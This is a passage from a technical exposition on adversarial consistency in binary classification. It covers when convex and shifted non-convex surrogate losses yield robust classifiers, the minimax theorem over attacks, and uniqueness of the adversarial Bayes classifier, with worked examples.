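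The failure requires an exact tie. In the earlier two-point example, with weights of 60% and 40%, minimizing the hinge risk also minimized the adversarial error. With a near tie, however, a small excess surrogate risk can still accompany a large excess error. With weights of 51% and 49%, the smallest adversarial hinge risk is 0.98 and the smallest adversarial error is 0.49. The function with scores of 1/100 and −1/100 has a hinge risk of 1.01 and an adversarial error of 1, so its excess risk is only 0.03 but its excess error is 0.51. The hinge loss is still consistent for this distribution, because any function that errs on both points has a hinge risk of at least 1. But this bound rules out such functions only when the hinge risk is less than 0.02 above its minimum. Without an adversary, an excess hinge risk of 0.02 implies an excess error of at most 0.02.

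A tie may also affect only part of the data. Suppose the labels are coin flips for 10% of the inputs, while the other 90% form two cleanly labelled groups, each more than 2ε away from the other and from the noisy inputs. Suppose also that a sequence of functions has scores of 1 and −1 around the clean groups, and a fine pattern of 1/n and −1/n around the noisy inputs. Its adversarial hinge risk tends to the minimum, 0.1, but its adversarial error is 10%, when the best possible is 5%. Convex losses fail here as well, but the excess adversarial error cannot exceed half the share of noisy data.

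Even textbook distributions can produce a tie. Frank (2024), in *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, considers two equally likely Gaussian classes on a line with the same variance. Convex losses are not consistent on this distribution once ε reaches half the distance between the means. At that radius the adversary can shift each class halfway towards the other, so that the two coincide. The best adversarial error is then 1/2, which a constant classifier attains, so no loss could give a useful robust classifier at such a large ε. For smaller ε, convex losses are consistent on this distribution.

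The theorem proves that bad near-minimizers exist, but not that gradient descent finds them, so it can't support the conclusions Awasthi and colleagues draw from it. They take it as evidence that the usual way of making networks robust "may have serious deficiencies", and add that the lack of a principled choice of loss may explain why adversarial accuracy is so much lower than ordinary accuracy. Some of that gap is unavoidable, since the best possible adversarial error is usually higher than the best ordinary error.

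Another repair keeps the convex loss but changes the threshold between the two predicted labels, which the definition of consistency fixes at a score of 0. Li and Telgarsky let the threshold vary, predicting +1 when f(x) is at least t. They show that the adversarial risk for a smooth, non-increasing convex loss φ is the integral over all t of the adversarial 0-1 risk at threshold t. In this integral, errors on label +1 are weighted by −φ′(t) and errors on label −1 by −φ′(−t). A small excess surrogate risk therefore means that f does well at most thresholds near 0, though perhaps not at 0 itself. On the two identical classes, f_n is wrong for both labels only at thresholds between −1/n and 1/n. This interval always contains 0, but its contribution to the integral vanishes as n grows. Any threshold above 1/n reduces the adversarial error to 1/2.

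For the logistic loss, their theorem bounds the excess adversarial error at the best threshold by about 1.22 times the square root of the excess adversarial logistic risk. An excess risk of 0.01 thus guarantees, for every distribution, that some threshold comes within about 12 percentage points of the best possible error. Finding that threshold requires estimating the adversarial error at many thresholds on held-out data. For a neural network, the accuracy of these estimates depends on the strength of the attack, and a weak attack makes a bad threshold look better than it is.

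## Which losses are consistent for every distribution, and the proof

The counterexample with two identical classes defeats every continuous loss for which 0 is a best score at a tie. Frank and Niles-Weed proved that this is the only obstacle. Their theorem covers every φ that is continuous, non-negative and non-increasing and that tends to 0 as the margin grows. Such a φ is adversarially consistent if and only if

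C*(1/2) < φ(0).

That is, when the two classes are equally likely, some score must have a strictly lower expected loss than a score of 0. The counterexample proves the "only if" half, and the "if" half needs a separate proof. As far as Frank and Niles-Weed knew, nobody had shown any loss to be adversarially consistent before.

### Reading the condition

The assumptions on φ are mild, and the hinge, logistic, exponential and sigmoid losses all satisfy them. The requirement that φ tends to 0 only fixes an additive constant, which does not affect excess risk. The consistency condition does not involve ε, the norm or the input dimension, so one short calculation with φ determines whether the loss is consistent for every adversary of this kind.

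Some score ±a beats 0 at a tie exactly when

φ(0) − φ(a) > φ(−a) − φ(0).

The loss has to fall more from 0 to a than it rises from 0 to −a. A convex loss never does this, because it is at least as steep to the left of 0 as to the right.

Frank (2025) gives a matching criterion for the case without an adversary: φ is consistent if and only if C*(η) < φ(0) for every η other than 1/2. With an adversary, the inequality must also hold at η = 1/2. Every adversarially consistent loss is therefore consistent in the ordinary sense. In fact, the inequality at 1/2 implies all the others. For each fixed score, the conditional risk is a straight line in η, so C*, the minimum over scores, is concave. C* is also symmetric around 1/2, because swapping the labels and flipping the sign of the score leaves the conditional risk unchanged. A concave function that is symmetric around 1/2 is largest there, so if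 C*(1/2) is below φ(0), every other C*(η) is too.

### Losses that meet the condition

Meunier and colleagues had already proposed a family of candidates. The sigmoid and the ramp fail because each is a constant plus an odd function, which makes every score equally good at a tie. Moving such a loss to the right repairs this. A shifted odd loss has the form

φ(α) = λ + ψ(α − τ), with a shift τ > 0,

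where ψ is odd, continuous and non-increasing, decreases strictly near 0 and never goes below −λ. Since ψ is odd, the average loss at a tie is

½ φ(α) + ½ φ(−α) = λ + ½ (ψ(α − τ) − ψ(α + τ)).

The difference in the brackets is never negative, because ψ is non-increasing, and it tends to 0 as α grows, because ψ levels off. So C*(1/2) = λ. The loss at 0 is λ + ψ(−τ) = λ − ψ(τ), which is larger than λ because ψ(τ) is negative. Every shifted odd loss therefore meets the condition, however small the shift.

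The shifted sigmoid is 1/(1 + e^(α − τ)). (With τ = 0, this is half the loss 1 − tanh(kα) at k = 1/2.) The ramp loss can be written as min(1, max(0, (1 − α)/2)). Shifting it by 1 means replacing α with α − 1, which gives

min(1, max(0, (2 − α)/2)) = min(1, max(0, 1 − α/2)).

This is the ρ-margin loss with ρ = 2. The ρ-margin loss equals 1 for margins up to 0, then falls linearly to 0 at a margin of ρ. Stretching the ramp before shifting it gives the loss for any other value of ρ. A shift of 1 is also the smallest that makes the ramp an upper bound on the 0-1 loss.

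| Loss | φ(α) | φ(0) | C*(1/2) | Best scores at a tie | Adversarially consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − α) | 1 | 1 | all from −1 to 1 | no |
| Logistic | log(1 + e^(−α)) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 | no |
| Sigmoid | 1/(1 + e^α) | 0.5 | 0.5 | all | no |
| Shifted sigmoid, τ = 1 | 1/(1 + e^(α − 1)) | 0.731 | 0.5 | ±∞ in the limit | yes |
| ρ-margin | min(1, max(0, 1 − α/ρ)) | 1 | 0.5 | ρ and above, −ρ and below | yes |

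All five losses are consistent without an adversary, but small scores are suboptimal for only the last two when both classes are equally likely. On the two identical classes, the function that scores 1/n at the centre and −1/n elsewhere has an adversarial ρ-margin risk of 1, while a constant score of ρ has a risk of 1/2. With the shifted sigmoid, the risk of the first function approaches 0.731 as n grows, against a minimum of 0.5. The sequence used against the hinge loss therefore does not approach the minimum risk for either loss.

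This rules out one bad sequence, but the theorem has to rule out bad sequences on all distributions, including those where the classes overlap only after the attack.

### Attacks as distributions

Without an adversary, we can prove consistency by analyzing each input separately. With an adversary, this works for the attacked inputs but not for the original ones. In the two-point example, moving the +1 point onto x₂ turned the problem into one without an adversary that had the same best error, and something similar happens for every distribution.

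Let P be the data distribution. An attack is any distribution Q that the adversary can produce from P by moving each input at most ε without changing its label. The adversary may split the probability at a point and move the parts to different points. Formally, Q is an attack if there is a joint distribution of triples (x, x′, y), called a coupling, such that (x, y) follows P, (x′, y) follows Q, and ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε with probability 1.

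In optimal transport, the Wasserstein-∞ distance between two distributions is the smallest t such that one can turn the first into the second without moving any probability further than t. The attacks on P are thus the distributions within Wasserstein-∞ distance ε of P, provided that no probability may move from one label to the other.

Take any function f and any attack Q. The supremum of the loss over the ball around x is at least the loss at x′, because x′ lies in that ball. Averaging over the coupling shows that the adversarial surrogate risk of f on P is at least its ordinary surrogate risk on Q. The latter is an average of conditional risks, none of which is below its minimum. Let η′(x′) be the probability of label +1 at an attacked input x′. Then

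(adversarial risk of f on P) ≥ (ordinary risk of f on Q) ≥ D(Q), where D(Q) is the average of C*(η′(x′)) over Q.

So D(Q) is a lower bound on the adversarial surrogate risk of every function. The same inequalities hold for the 0-1 loss, with min(η′, 1 − η′) in place of C*(η′). The average of min(η′, 1 − η′), written D₀₁(Q), is the best possible error rate on the attacked data.

The minimax theorem states that the best of these lower bounds is exact, meaning that the largest D(Q) over all attacks equals the smallest adversarial surrogate risk over all functions. Some attack attains this maximum, and any such attack is called optimal. If we view the problem as a game in which the learner picks f and the adversary picks Q, the theorem shows that neither player gains an advantage by moving second and responding to the other's choice.

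Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, proved this for the 0-1 loss when both classes have densities. They also showed that both players have optimal choices, so the game has an equilibrium in which neither player randomizes. Frank and Niles-Weed (2022), in *Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification*, extended the theorem to surrogate losses and dropped the density assumption.

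Frank and Niles-Weed's extension covers non-convex φ, even though duality theorems usually need convexity. Instead of working with f, they work with the two losses it produces at each input, h₊ = φ(f) for label +1 and h₋ = φ(−f) for label −1. The adversarial risk is convex in the pair (h₊, h₋) for any φ, because the supremum of a sum is at most the sum of the suprema. They then enlarge the problem to all non-negative pairs that satisfy η h₊ + (1 − η) h₋ ≥ C*(η) at every input and for every η. The enlarged problem is convex, so the standard Fenchel–Rockafellar duality theorem applies. It includes pairs that no single f produces, but they prove that these extra pairs do not lower the minimum.

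The ρ-margin loss then gives the 0-1 version for all distributions with little extra work. Its C*(η) is min(η, 1 − η), so D and D₀₁ coincide, and the loss is never below the 0-1 loss. Hence the largest D₀₁ equals the smallest adversarial ρ-margin risk, which is at least the smallest adversarial classification risk. That risk is at least the largest D₀₁, so all three are equal.

In the two-point example, x₁ holds 60% of the data and x₂ holds 40%. If the adversary moves all of the +1 data onto x₂, all the data sit at x₂ with η′ = 0.6. D(Q) is then C*(0.6), which is 0.8 for the hinge loss and 0.673 for the logistic loss. Constant functions attain both values, so this attack is optimal for both losses. Moving only two thirds of the +1 data creates an exact tie at x₂ and leaves 20% of the data at x₁. This attack is still optimal for the hinge loss, since D(Q) is again 0.8, but not for the logistic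 loss, where D(Q) is only 0.555. An optimal attack for one loss therefore need not be optimal for another, but Frank and Niles-Weed (2022) show that there is always an attack that is optimal for every loss at once.

They suggest that this may explain transfer attacks, in which a perturbation computed against one network also fools another. An optimal attack is the worst attack on every function that minimizes the adversarial surrogate risk, so it depends more on the data than on the model. This explanation is tentative at best, since trained networks only approximately minimize this risk, and Frank and Niles-Weed leave the computation of optimal attacks open.

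### What a small excess risk implies

Fix a φ with C*(1/2) < φ(0) and an optimal attack Q for it. Let f be a function whose adversarial surrogate risk exceeds the minimum by e. The argument follows Frank and Niles-Weed but uses Markov's inequality instead of their limits and subsequences, to keep the size of each error explicit.

By the minimax theorem, D(Q) equals the minimum adversarial risk on P, so the adversarial risk of f on P exceeds D(Q) by exactly e. The ordinary risk of f on Q lies between these two values, so it differs from each by at most e.

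One gap gives the score condition, which is that the excess conditional risk C(η′(x′), f(x′)) − C*(η′(x′)) is at most e on average over Q. So f nearly minimizes the ordinary surrogate risk on the attacked data.

The other gap gives the attack condition. On average over the coupling, the largest loss in the ball around x exceeds the loss at x′ by at most e. So Q is nearly the worst attack on f, even though the adversary's choice of Q does not depend on f.

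Frank and Niles-Weed call the pair approximate complementary slackness, after the conditions in convex optimization that link the solutions of a problem and its dual. For an exact minimizer, e is 0 and both conditions hold exactly.

If f met both conditions with the 0-1 loss in place of φ, the proof would be complete. The attack condition would make the adversarial error of f nearly equal to its error rate on Q, and the score condition would make that error rate nearly equal to D₀₁(Q), a lower bound on every classifier's adversarial error. The remaining step is to pass from φ to the 0-1 loss.

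The difficulty is that the 0-1 loss jumps at 0. Even if φ(y f(x′)) is close to the worst loss in the ball, the corresponding scores could be 1/100 and −1/100, which give different labels. That requires f to have scores near 0 on the attacked data, which the score condition prevents.

### Why scores stay away from zero

The claim is that there are constants c > 0 and δ > 0, depending only on φ, such that for every η, any score between −c and c has a conditional risk at least δ above the minimum.

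To see why, split the conditional risk into two parts:

C(η, α) = ½ (φ(α) + φ(−α)) + (η − ½)(φ(α) − φ(−α)).

Let a be the smallest non-negative score that minimizes the first part. It may be infinite, as for the shifted sigmoid. Since C*(1/2) is below φ(0), a is not 0. If η is above 1/2, the score a is strictly better than any score strictly between −a and a. The first part is strictly larger at such a score than at a, by the choice of a, and the second part is no smaller, because φ(α) − φ(−α) never increases with α. For η below 1/2, the same argument shows that −a is strictly better, and at η = 1/2 only the first part matters. So no score strictly between −a and a is optimal for any η.

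For any c between 0 and a, the excess conditional risk is continuous and positive on the set of all η from 0 to 1 and all scores from −c to c. This set is closed and bounded, so the excess risk has a smallest value δ there. Frank and Niles-Weed choose c as the largest score at which φ is halfway between φ(0) and φ(a), so φ(c) is below φ(0) and every score above c has a loss below φ(c).

For the ρ-margin loss, a is ρ and c is ρ/2. A score α between 0 and ρ/2 has conditional risk 1 − ηα/ρ, and the minimum conditional risk is min(η, 1 − η). The difference between the two is smallest at η = 1/2 and α = ρ/2, so δ is 1/4.

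By the score condition and Markov's inequality, the share of attacked data with scores between −c and c is at most e/δ. For example, with the ρ-margin loss and an excess risk of 0.01, at most 4% of the attacked data has a score within ρ/2 of zero.

### Finishing the proof

Write g for φ(0) − φ(c), which is positive.

We first bound the error rate of f on the attacked data. Scores between −c and c contribute at most e/δ to the excess error, since that is the most data they can cover. Consider any other attacked input where f has the wrong sign, say η′ > 1/2 and f(x′) = −s with s > c. Replacing the score −s by s would change the conditional risk by

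C(η′, −s) − C(η′, s) = (2η′ − 1)(φ(−s) − φ(s)) ≥ (2η′ − 1) g,

because φ(−s) is at least φ(0) and φ(s) is below φ(c). The excess surrogate risk at this input is therefore at least g times the excess 0-1 risk, which is 2η′ − 1. By the score condition, inputs of this kind add at most e/g to the excess error. So the error rate of f on Q exceeds D₀₁(Q) by at most e/δ + e/g.

Next we compare the error rate on Q with the adversarial error on P. They differ only if f labels x′ correctly but errs somewhere else in the ball around x. Suppose this happens and the label is +1. Except for the share e/δ with scores near 0, f(x′) is above c, so the loss at x′ is below φ(c). Somewhere in the ball f is 0 or negative, so the largest loss there is at least φ(0). The largest loss in the ball therefore exceeds the loss at x′ by more than g. By the attack condition and Markov's inequality, this happens with probability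 at most e/g. The argument for label −1 is the same with signs reversed. The adversarial error of f thus exceeds its error rate on Q by at most e/δ + e/g.

Adding the two bounds shows that the adversarial error of f is at most D₀₁(Q) + 2e/δ + 2e/g. No classifier has an adversarial error below D₀₁(Q), so f is within 2e/δ + 2e/g of the best possible. The constants δ and g do not depend on f or on the distribution. Therefore, whenever e tends to 0 along a sequence of functions, their adversarial error tends to its minimum, which means that φ is adversarially consistent.

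The proof also shows that D₀₁(Q) equals the smallest adversarial error. Since Q was an optimal attack for φ, every optimal attack for an adversarially consistent loss is also optimal for the 0-1 loss. The bound is linear in e, but its constant is poor. For the ρ-margin loss the bound is 12e, while a direct argument gives e.

The only deep result the proof uses is the minimax theorem for the surrogate, which gives an attack Q with D(Q) equal to the minimum. For the 0-1 loss, the last step needs only the easy inequality. According to the 2023 paper, the same technique works for other perturbation sets, as long as similar existence and minimax theorems hold for them.

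### Where the proof fails for convex losses

When C*(1/2) = φ(0), the proof still holds up to the two conditions, because the minimax theorem does not need C*(1/2) < φ(0). But the δ that the rest of the proof needs no longer exists. For the hinge loss, a score of 0 has an excess conditional risk of |2η − 1|, which tends to 0 as η approaches 1/2, so no single δ works for all η, and none works at η = 1/2.

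The example with two identical classes shows the problem. There the adversary can leave every input where it is, since the labels are already tied and D(Q) = φ(0) is the minimum. Under the hinge loss, the function that scores 1/100 at the centre and −1/100 elsewhere has an adversarial risk of 1.01, so e = 0.01. At a tie, every score between −1 and 1 is optimal, so the gap in the score condition is 0. The gap in the attack condition is 0.01, because moving an input with label −1 to the centre raises its loss from 0.99 to 1.01, while moving an input with label +1 doesn't raise its loss. Both conditions therefore hold almost exactly.

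The score condition also holds for the 0-1 loss, because the function errs on half the unmoved data, the lowest error possible with tied labels. The attack condition fails. The function classifies each input with label −1 correctly at its original position and incorrectly at the centre, so the adversarial error is 1 while the error rate on Q is 1/2. The failure comes entirely from a loss difference of 0.02 that straddles zero.

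The same calculation with the unshifted sigmoid explains an earlier partial result. Meunier and colleagues studied losses that decrease from 1 to 0 and are a constant plus an odd function, shifted or not. They proved that the smallest adversarial risk for such a loss equals the smallest adversarial classification risk, and that both have the same optimal attacks. They deduced that any sequence that minimizes the adversarial surrogate risk also minimizes the error rate on an optimal attack. This property, which is the score condition carried over to the 0-1 loss, does not imply adversarial consistency, because it holds for the unshifted sigmoid, which is not adversarially consistent. They recognized this gap and wrote that the shift was probably the missing element, but that they had not managed to use it. In the proof above, the shift makes δ positive.

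### Calibration and consistency coincide again

Before anyone had proved consistency, Meunier and colleagues worked out when a loss is adversarially calibrated. They found that such a loss must be calibrated in the ordinary sense, and that a score of 0 must not minimize the expected loss when the two classes are equally likely. These two properties are enough if φ is also non-increasing and strictly decreasing near 0. The second property is equivalent to C*(1/2) < φ(0), so the conditions for calibration and consistency are identical.

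This was not obvious, because the usual argument from calibration to consistency fails on the two-point example. The new proof checks the conditional risk only on the attacked data, where near-minimizers do have small excess risk at nearly every input.

Consistency for every distribution always implies calibration. Meunier and colleagues show that calibration implies C*(1/2) < φ(0), and Frank and Niles-Weed show that this inequality implies consistency for every distribution. Adversarial calibration and adversarial consistency for every distribution are therefore equivalent for every φ that satisfies their assumptions, provided the learner may choose any measurable function.

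The ρ-margin loss is flat for all negative margins, so it is not strictly decreasing near 0 and does not meet the sufficient condition for calibration from Meunier and colleagues. The circle of implications shows that it is still calibrated, because it is consistent. Meunier and colleagues' conjecture that shifted odd losses are adversarially consistent is now a theorem.

These results do not necessarily hold for a restricted class, such as linear models. In the minimax theorem, the adversary faces the best of all possible functions, and the best linear function may be much worse.

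### The price of a consistent loss

A loss that meets the condition cannot be convex, so its risk may have local minima that are not global, even for a linear model, where the adversarial hinge and logistic risks have none. The usual losses of this kind also have gradients that vanish far from 0, so they do little to correct the most badly misclassified examples. The ρ-margin loss has no slope at any negative margin, so a training example that the attack has pushed onto the wrong side contributes nothing to the next update. The shifted sigmoid with τ = 1 has a slope there, but at a margin of −5 its size is about 0.0025, compared with 0.99 for the logistic loss.

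The theorem asks for less than this, though. Take the hinge loss and reduce its slope on the negative side from 1 to some r below 1:

φ(α) = max(0, 1 − α) for α ≥ 0, and 1 − rα for α < 0.

This is the ρ-margin loss with ρ = 1 when r = 0, and the hinge loss when r = 1. At a tie, the best scores are 1 and −1, and their average loss is (1 + r)/2, which is below φ(0) = 1 whenever r < 1. Every loss with r < 1 is therefore adversarially consistent, and if r > 0 as well, its gradient never vanishes on misclassified examples. These losses are still not convex, because the slope gets steeper at 0 as the margin increases.

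This example also suggests that knowing whether a loss is consistent may not tell us much. With r = 0.99 the loss is consistent for every distribution, but it is almost indistinguishable from the hinge loss, which is not. On the two identical classes its smallest adversarial risk is 0.995, and functions with tiny scores of mixed sign have a risk barely above 1 and an adversarial error of 1. The guarantee excludes these functions only once training gets within 0.005 of the minimum. A useful consistent loss needs a sizeable gap between φ(0) and C*(1/2). Relative to φ(0), this gap is largest for losses that are flat on the negative side, so a stronger guarantee tends to come with a less helpful gradient.

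Consistency also doesn't guarantee that a loss correctly ranks two classifiers that are both far from optimal. In *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, Le, Dao and colleagues (2025) found that a loss orders classifiers by their worst-case error, for every finite data set and every radius, only if it is a positive multiple of the 0-1 loss plus a constant that may depend on the label. No continuous surrogate meets this condition, including the consistent ones.

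Suppose there are 100 data points and the loss is the ρ-margin loss. A classifier that is right on all of them with a worst-case margin of ρ/200 has a surrogate risk of 0.995. A classifier that is right on one point, with a margin of ρ, and wrong on the other 99 has a lower surrogate risk of 0.99. This does not contradict the theorem, because both risks are far from 0, the minimum for well-separated data. But training often stops far from the minimum. Le and colleagues found pairs of trained CIFAR-10 networks in which the network with the lower cross-entropy, the usual loss for neural networks, had the higher error rate under their attacks.

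In at least one case, the robust training problem for linear classifiers itself leads to a bounded loss. Le and colleagues describe a 2023 result by Ho-Nguyen and Wright, who showed that training a linear binary classifier against a distributional adversary amounts to minimizing a regularized ramp loss. This adversary has a budget for the average distance it moves the data, whereas the adversary in the consistency theorem has a limit for each input. Minimizing the regularized ramp loss is also a nonconvex problem.

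## When convex losses work: uniqueness of the adversarial Bayes classifier

Most adversarial training still uses convex losses, so it matters which distributions make them fail. In every failure so far, the adversary could make both labels equally likely for a sizeable share of the data. Several classifiers are then optimal, and they disagree in a way that an adversary can exploit. For data with a density, this is the only way a convex loss can fail. Stating this result exactly requires defining when two optimal classifiers count as the same.

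### Equivalence up to degeneracy

The set A of inputs that a classifier labels +1 determines the classifier. Without an adversary, two Bayes classifiers count as the same if they differ only on a set of probability zero. This criterion is too loose with an adversary, because changing the labels on such a set can change the adversarial error. On the two identical classes from the earlier counterexample, labelling everything −1 has an adversarial error of 1/2, and switching the label of the centre alone raises it to 1.

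It is also too strict. In the earlier example, 10% of the data, all from class −1, is spread over the middle interval [−1/4, 1/4], with class +1 on either side. For ε between 1/8 and 1/4, labelling the whole line +1 is optimal and misclassifies only that 10%. The adversarial error stays at 10% if any subset S of the shorter interval from −1/4 + ε to 1/4 − ε is labelled −1 instead. No class +1 input lies within ε of S, so class +1 still has no errors. S is too short to contain a ball of radius ε, so an adversary can still move every class −1 input to a point labelled +1. S can be empty, this whole shorter interval or just the rational numbers in it, so optimal classifiers can differ on inputs that occur with positive probability.

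Frank therefore calls two adversarial Bayes classifiers A₁ and A₂ equivalent up to degeneracy if every set E with

A₁ ∩ A₂ ⊆ E ⊆ A₁ ∪ A₂

is an adversarial Bayes classifier too. The adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy if any two of them are equivalent in this sense. As a picture, lay the two classifiers over each other like maps and shade the region where their labels differ. Then relabel the shaded region however you like, in stripes or speck by speck. If no relabelling raises the adversarial error, the two are equivalent. All the classifiers in the middle-interval example pass. The two constant classifiers on identical classes fail, since they disagree everywhere and fine stripes have an error of 1.

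Equivalent classifiers can still differ in ordinary accuracy. At ε = 1/8, labelling everything +1 misclassifies 10% of the unattacked data, while labelling [−1/8, 1/8] as −1 misclassifies 5%, although both have the same adversarial error.

Frank proves that, for data with a density, the adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy exactly when class −1 contributes the same amount to the adversarial error of every adversarial Bayes classifier. This is quicker to check than trying out relabellings. The total error is the same for all of these classifiers by definition, so class +1's contribution is then fixed too. In the middle-interval example with ε above 1/8, all 10 percentage points of error always come from class −1, so uniqueness holds. When the two classes are identical, uniqueness fails because the 50 points come entirely from class −1 or entirely from class +1, depending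 on which constant label one picks.

### The equivalence theorem

Suppose the data distribution has a density, and let φ be a loss that is consistent without an adversary and satisfies C*(1/2) = φ(0). Frank (2024) proved that φ is adversarially consistent for this distribution if and only if the adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy.

The hinge, logistic and exponential losses all meet the conditions on φ, and so does the unshifted sigmoid, which is not convex. Whether the adversarial Bayes classifier is unique depends on the distribution, the norm and ε, but not on φ. These losses are therefore either all consistent or all inconsistent on a given problem.

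Equivalently, the adversarial Bayes classifier is unique if and only if, under some optimal attack, the inputs for which both labels are equally likely have total probability zero.

The density assumption is there to make equivalence up to degeneracy transitive, so that it sorts optimal classifiers into groups. Frank shows that transitivity always holds with a density but can fail without one. In Frank's example, half the data lies at −ε with label −1 and the other half at ε with label +1. The sets (0, ∞), [0, ∞) and the whole line are all adversarial Bayes classifiers, each with an error of 1/2. The set (0, ∞) is equivalent to [0, ∞), which differs from it by a single point, and [0, ∞) is equivalent to the whole line. But (0, ∞) is not equivalent to the whole line, because adding some points just left of 0 to (0, ∞), but not 0 itself, lets the adversary fool the classifier on both inputs.

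### Why uniqueness is enough

The proof for losses with C*(1/2) < φ(0) relies on the fact that scores near 0 have an excess conditional risk of at least some δ > 0, whatever the label probability η′ at the attacked input. For a convex loss, this bound fails only as η′ approaches 1/2, so one can set aside the points where η′ is close to 1/2 and apply the same proof to the rest.

Let Q be an attack that is optimal for φ, and let p(t) be the share of attacked data with η′ within t of 1/2. On the remaining data, C*(η′) is at most C*(1/2 − t), which equals φ(0) − K for some K > 0 because φ is consistent without an adversary. Choose c so that φ(c) = φ(0) − K/2. A score between −c and c then has a conditional risk of at least φ(0) − K/2, which is at least K/2 above the minimum. The earlier argument therefore applies to the remaining data, with both of its constants, δ and g, equal to K/2.

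On the near-ties, f can go wrong freely, but there is a limit to the harm. The labels there are close to coin flips, so f is right at the attacked input on at most a share 1/2 + t of them. In the worst case, the adversary finds an error elsewhere in the ball for all of those. Adding up, a function with excess surrogate risk e has an excess adversarial error of at most

(1/2 + 3t) p(t) + 8e/K.

As e tends to 0 with t fixed, and then t tends to 0, the second term vanishes and p(t) shrinks to the probability of an exact tie. So for any sequence that minimizes the adversarial surrogate risk, the excess adversarial error is at most half this probability in the limit. Under uniqueness, the attack that is optimal for every loss at once has no exact ties, so the excess error tends to 0.

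This half of the theorem does not need a density. It covers the earlier two-point example with weights of 60% and 40%, where the optimal attack leaves η′ = 0.6.

### A bad sequence from two optimal classifiers

Now suppose that uniqueness fails. Frank's construction uses a function η̂ from the minimax theory. This function is defined at every input and equals the label probability η′ on the attacked data. Let f₀(x) be the best score for η̂(x), taken to be 0 where η̂(x) = 1/2. Then f₀ minimizes the adversarial surrogate risk. The sets {η̂ > 1/2} and {η̂ ≥ 1/2} are both adversarial Bayes classifiers. Among all adversarial Bayes classifiers, the first makes the fewest errors on class −1 and the second makes the most.

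When uniqueness fails, these two error counts differ, so the two sets are not equivalent. Some set E between them is then not an adversarial Bayes classifier. Let f_n equal f₀ where η̂ ≠ 1/2. Where η̂ = 1/2, let f_n be 1/n inside E and −1/n outside it.

The changes affect an input's worst loss only if its ball contains a point where f₀ was 0. In that case the worst loss was already at least φ(0), so it rises by at most φ(−1/n) − φ(0). This bound tends to 0 as n grows, so the adversarial surrogate risk of f_n tends to its minimum. But f_n labels exactly the set E as +1, so for every n its adversarial error equals that of E, which is above the best possible.

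If the two classes have the same distribution, η̂ is 1/2 everywhere. Taking E to be only the centre then recovers the original counterexample to the adversarial consistency of convex losses.

### Classes that the adversary cannot confuse

The easiest case is a distribution on which some classifier has an adversarial error of 0. Every adversarial Bayes classifier then has zero adversarial error on each class, so they all have the same class errors and uniqueness holds.

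The earlier argument for the hinge loss extends to every loss that is consistent in the ordinary sense and tends to 0, and it does not require the distribution to have a density. Wherever the adversary can fool f, the worst loss is at least φ(0), so the adversarial surrogate risk is at least φ(0) times the adversarial error. The infimum of the surrogate risk is 0, so the adversarial error tends to 0 along any sequence of functions whose surrogate risk does.

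Even a small region of noisy labels rules this case out.

### Gaussian classes

Suppose two equally likely classes on a line are both normal with variance 1, and class −1 has mean 0 while class +1 has mean 2. The Bayes classifier is the threshold at 1. Under an attack that can move inputs by up to ε, it misclassifies every class −1 input above 1 − ε and every class +1 input below 1 + ε. Its adversarial error is therefore Φ(ε − 1), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. A constant classifier has an error of 1/2 for every ε.

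| ε | Error of the threshold at 1 | Error of a constant | Optimal | Unique up to degeneracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.309 | 0.5 | threshold | yes |
| 0.9 | 0.460 | 0.5 | threshold | yes |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | all three | no |
| 1.2 | 0.579 | 0.5 | both constants | no |

At ε = 0.5, the best attack shifts each class by 0.5 towards the other. The attacked classes have means 0.5 and 1.5, and the two labels are equally likely only at x = 1. Convex losses are consistent in this case. At ε = 1.2, the adversary can make the two classes coincide, so the labels are equally likely at every input. Both constant classifiers are then optimal, but they are not equivalent, because the threshold at 1 lies between them and is not optimal, with an error of 0.579.

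The function that equals 1/100 above 1 and −1/100 below 1 illustrates the difference. At ε = 1.2, its adversarial hinge risk is 1.0016, close to the minimum of 1, but its adversarial error is 0.079 above the minimum. At ε = 0.5, its adversarial hinge risk is 0.996, well above the minimum of 0.617, so training on the hinge loss would move away from this function.

Uniqueness can also survive at every radius. Suppose both classes have mean 0, class −1 has the larger standard deviation (σ₀ > σ₁), and class +1 has the higher peak after each density is weighted by its class's share. The adversarial Bayes classifier then predicts +1 on an interval (−b, b), and Frank gives a formula for b. With equal weights and standard deviations of 2 and 1, b is 1.36 without an attack, 2.35 at ε = 0.5 and 3.57 at ε = 1. Beyond b, class −1 has the higher weighted density even after the adversary has shifted both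 classes by ε, so ending the +1 region at b is strictly better than extending it. A constant classifier is therefore not optimal at any radius, though the interval's advantage can be tiny. At ε = 1 its adversarial error is 0.494, against 0.5 for a constant.

### Finding every optimal classifier on a line

Checking uniqueness requires knowing all the adversarial Bayes classifiers, but earlier work usually computed just one. Frank found a procedure that produces them all for one-dimensional data with a density.

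A ball of radius ε has length 2ε, so it doesn't fit into a shorter interval. If a classifier labels such an interval +1 between two stretches of −1, an adversary can move any class +1 input out of it, so switching the interval to −1 does not increase the adversarial risk. Frank proves that every adversarial Bayes classifier is equivalent up to degeneracy to one whose +1 and −1 intervals are all longer than 2ε.

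The boundary points of such a classifier are more than 2ε apart, so the adversary's strips around them do not overlap, and one can move each boundary point separately. Let p₁ and p₀ be the densities of the two classes, each weighted by the share of its class. Consider a point b with +1 on its left and −1 on its right. Moving b slightly to the right rescues class +1 inputs at b − ε and gives up class −1 inputs at b + ε. At the best b the two effects cancel:

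p₁(b − ε) = p₀(b + ε).

For a boundary point a with −1 on its left, the first-order condition is p₁(a + ε) = p₀(a − ε). A second-derivative condition then removes the solutions that are local maxima of the error. In well-behaved cases, only a few boundary points remain. One then compares the errors of all the classifiers these points allow, along with the two constant classifiers, and checks which of those with the lowest error are equivalent.

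For the earlier example of two overlapping classes with linear densities, the conditions have the solutions a = (1 − ε)/3 and b = (1 + ε)/3. The second-derivative condition rules out a, so the remaining candidates are the threshold at b and the two constant classifiers. The threshold and the better constant have equal adversarial risk only at a radius of about 0.22, above which the constant is better. At that radius, the threshold makes errors on both classes and the constant only on class −1, so uniqueness fails. Convex losses are therefore inconsistent at that radius and consistent at all others.

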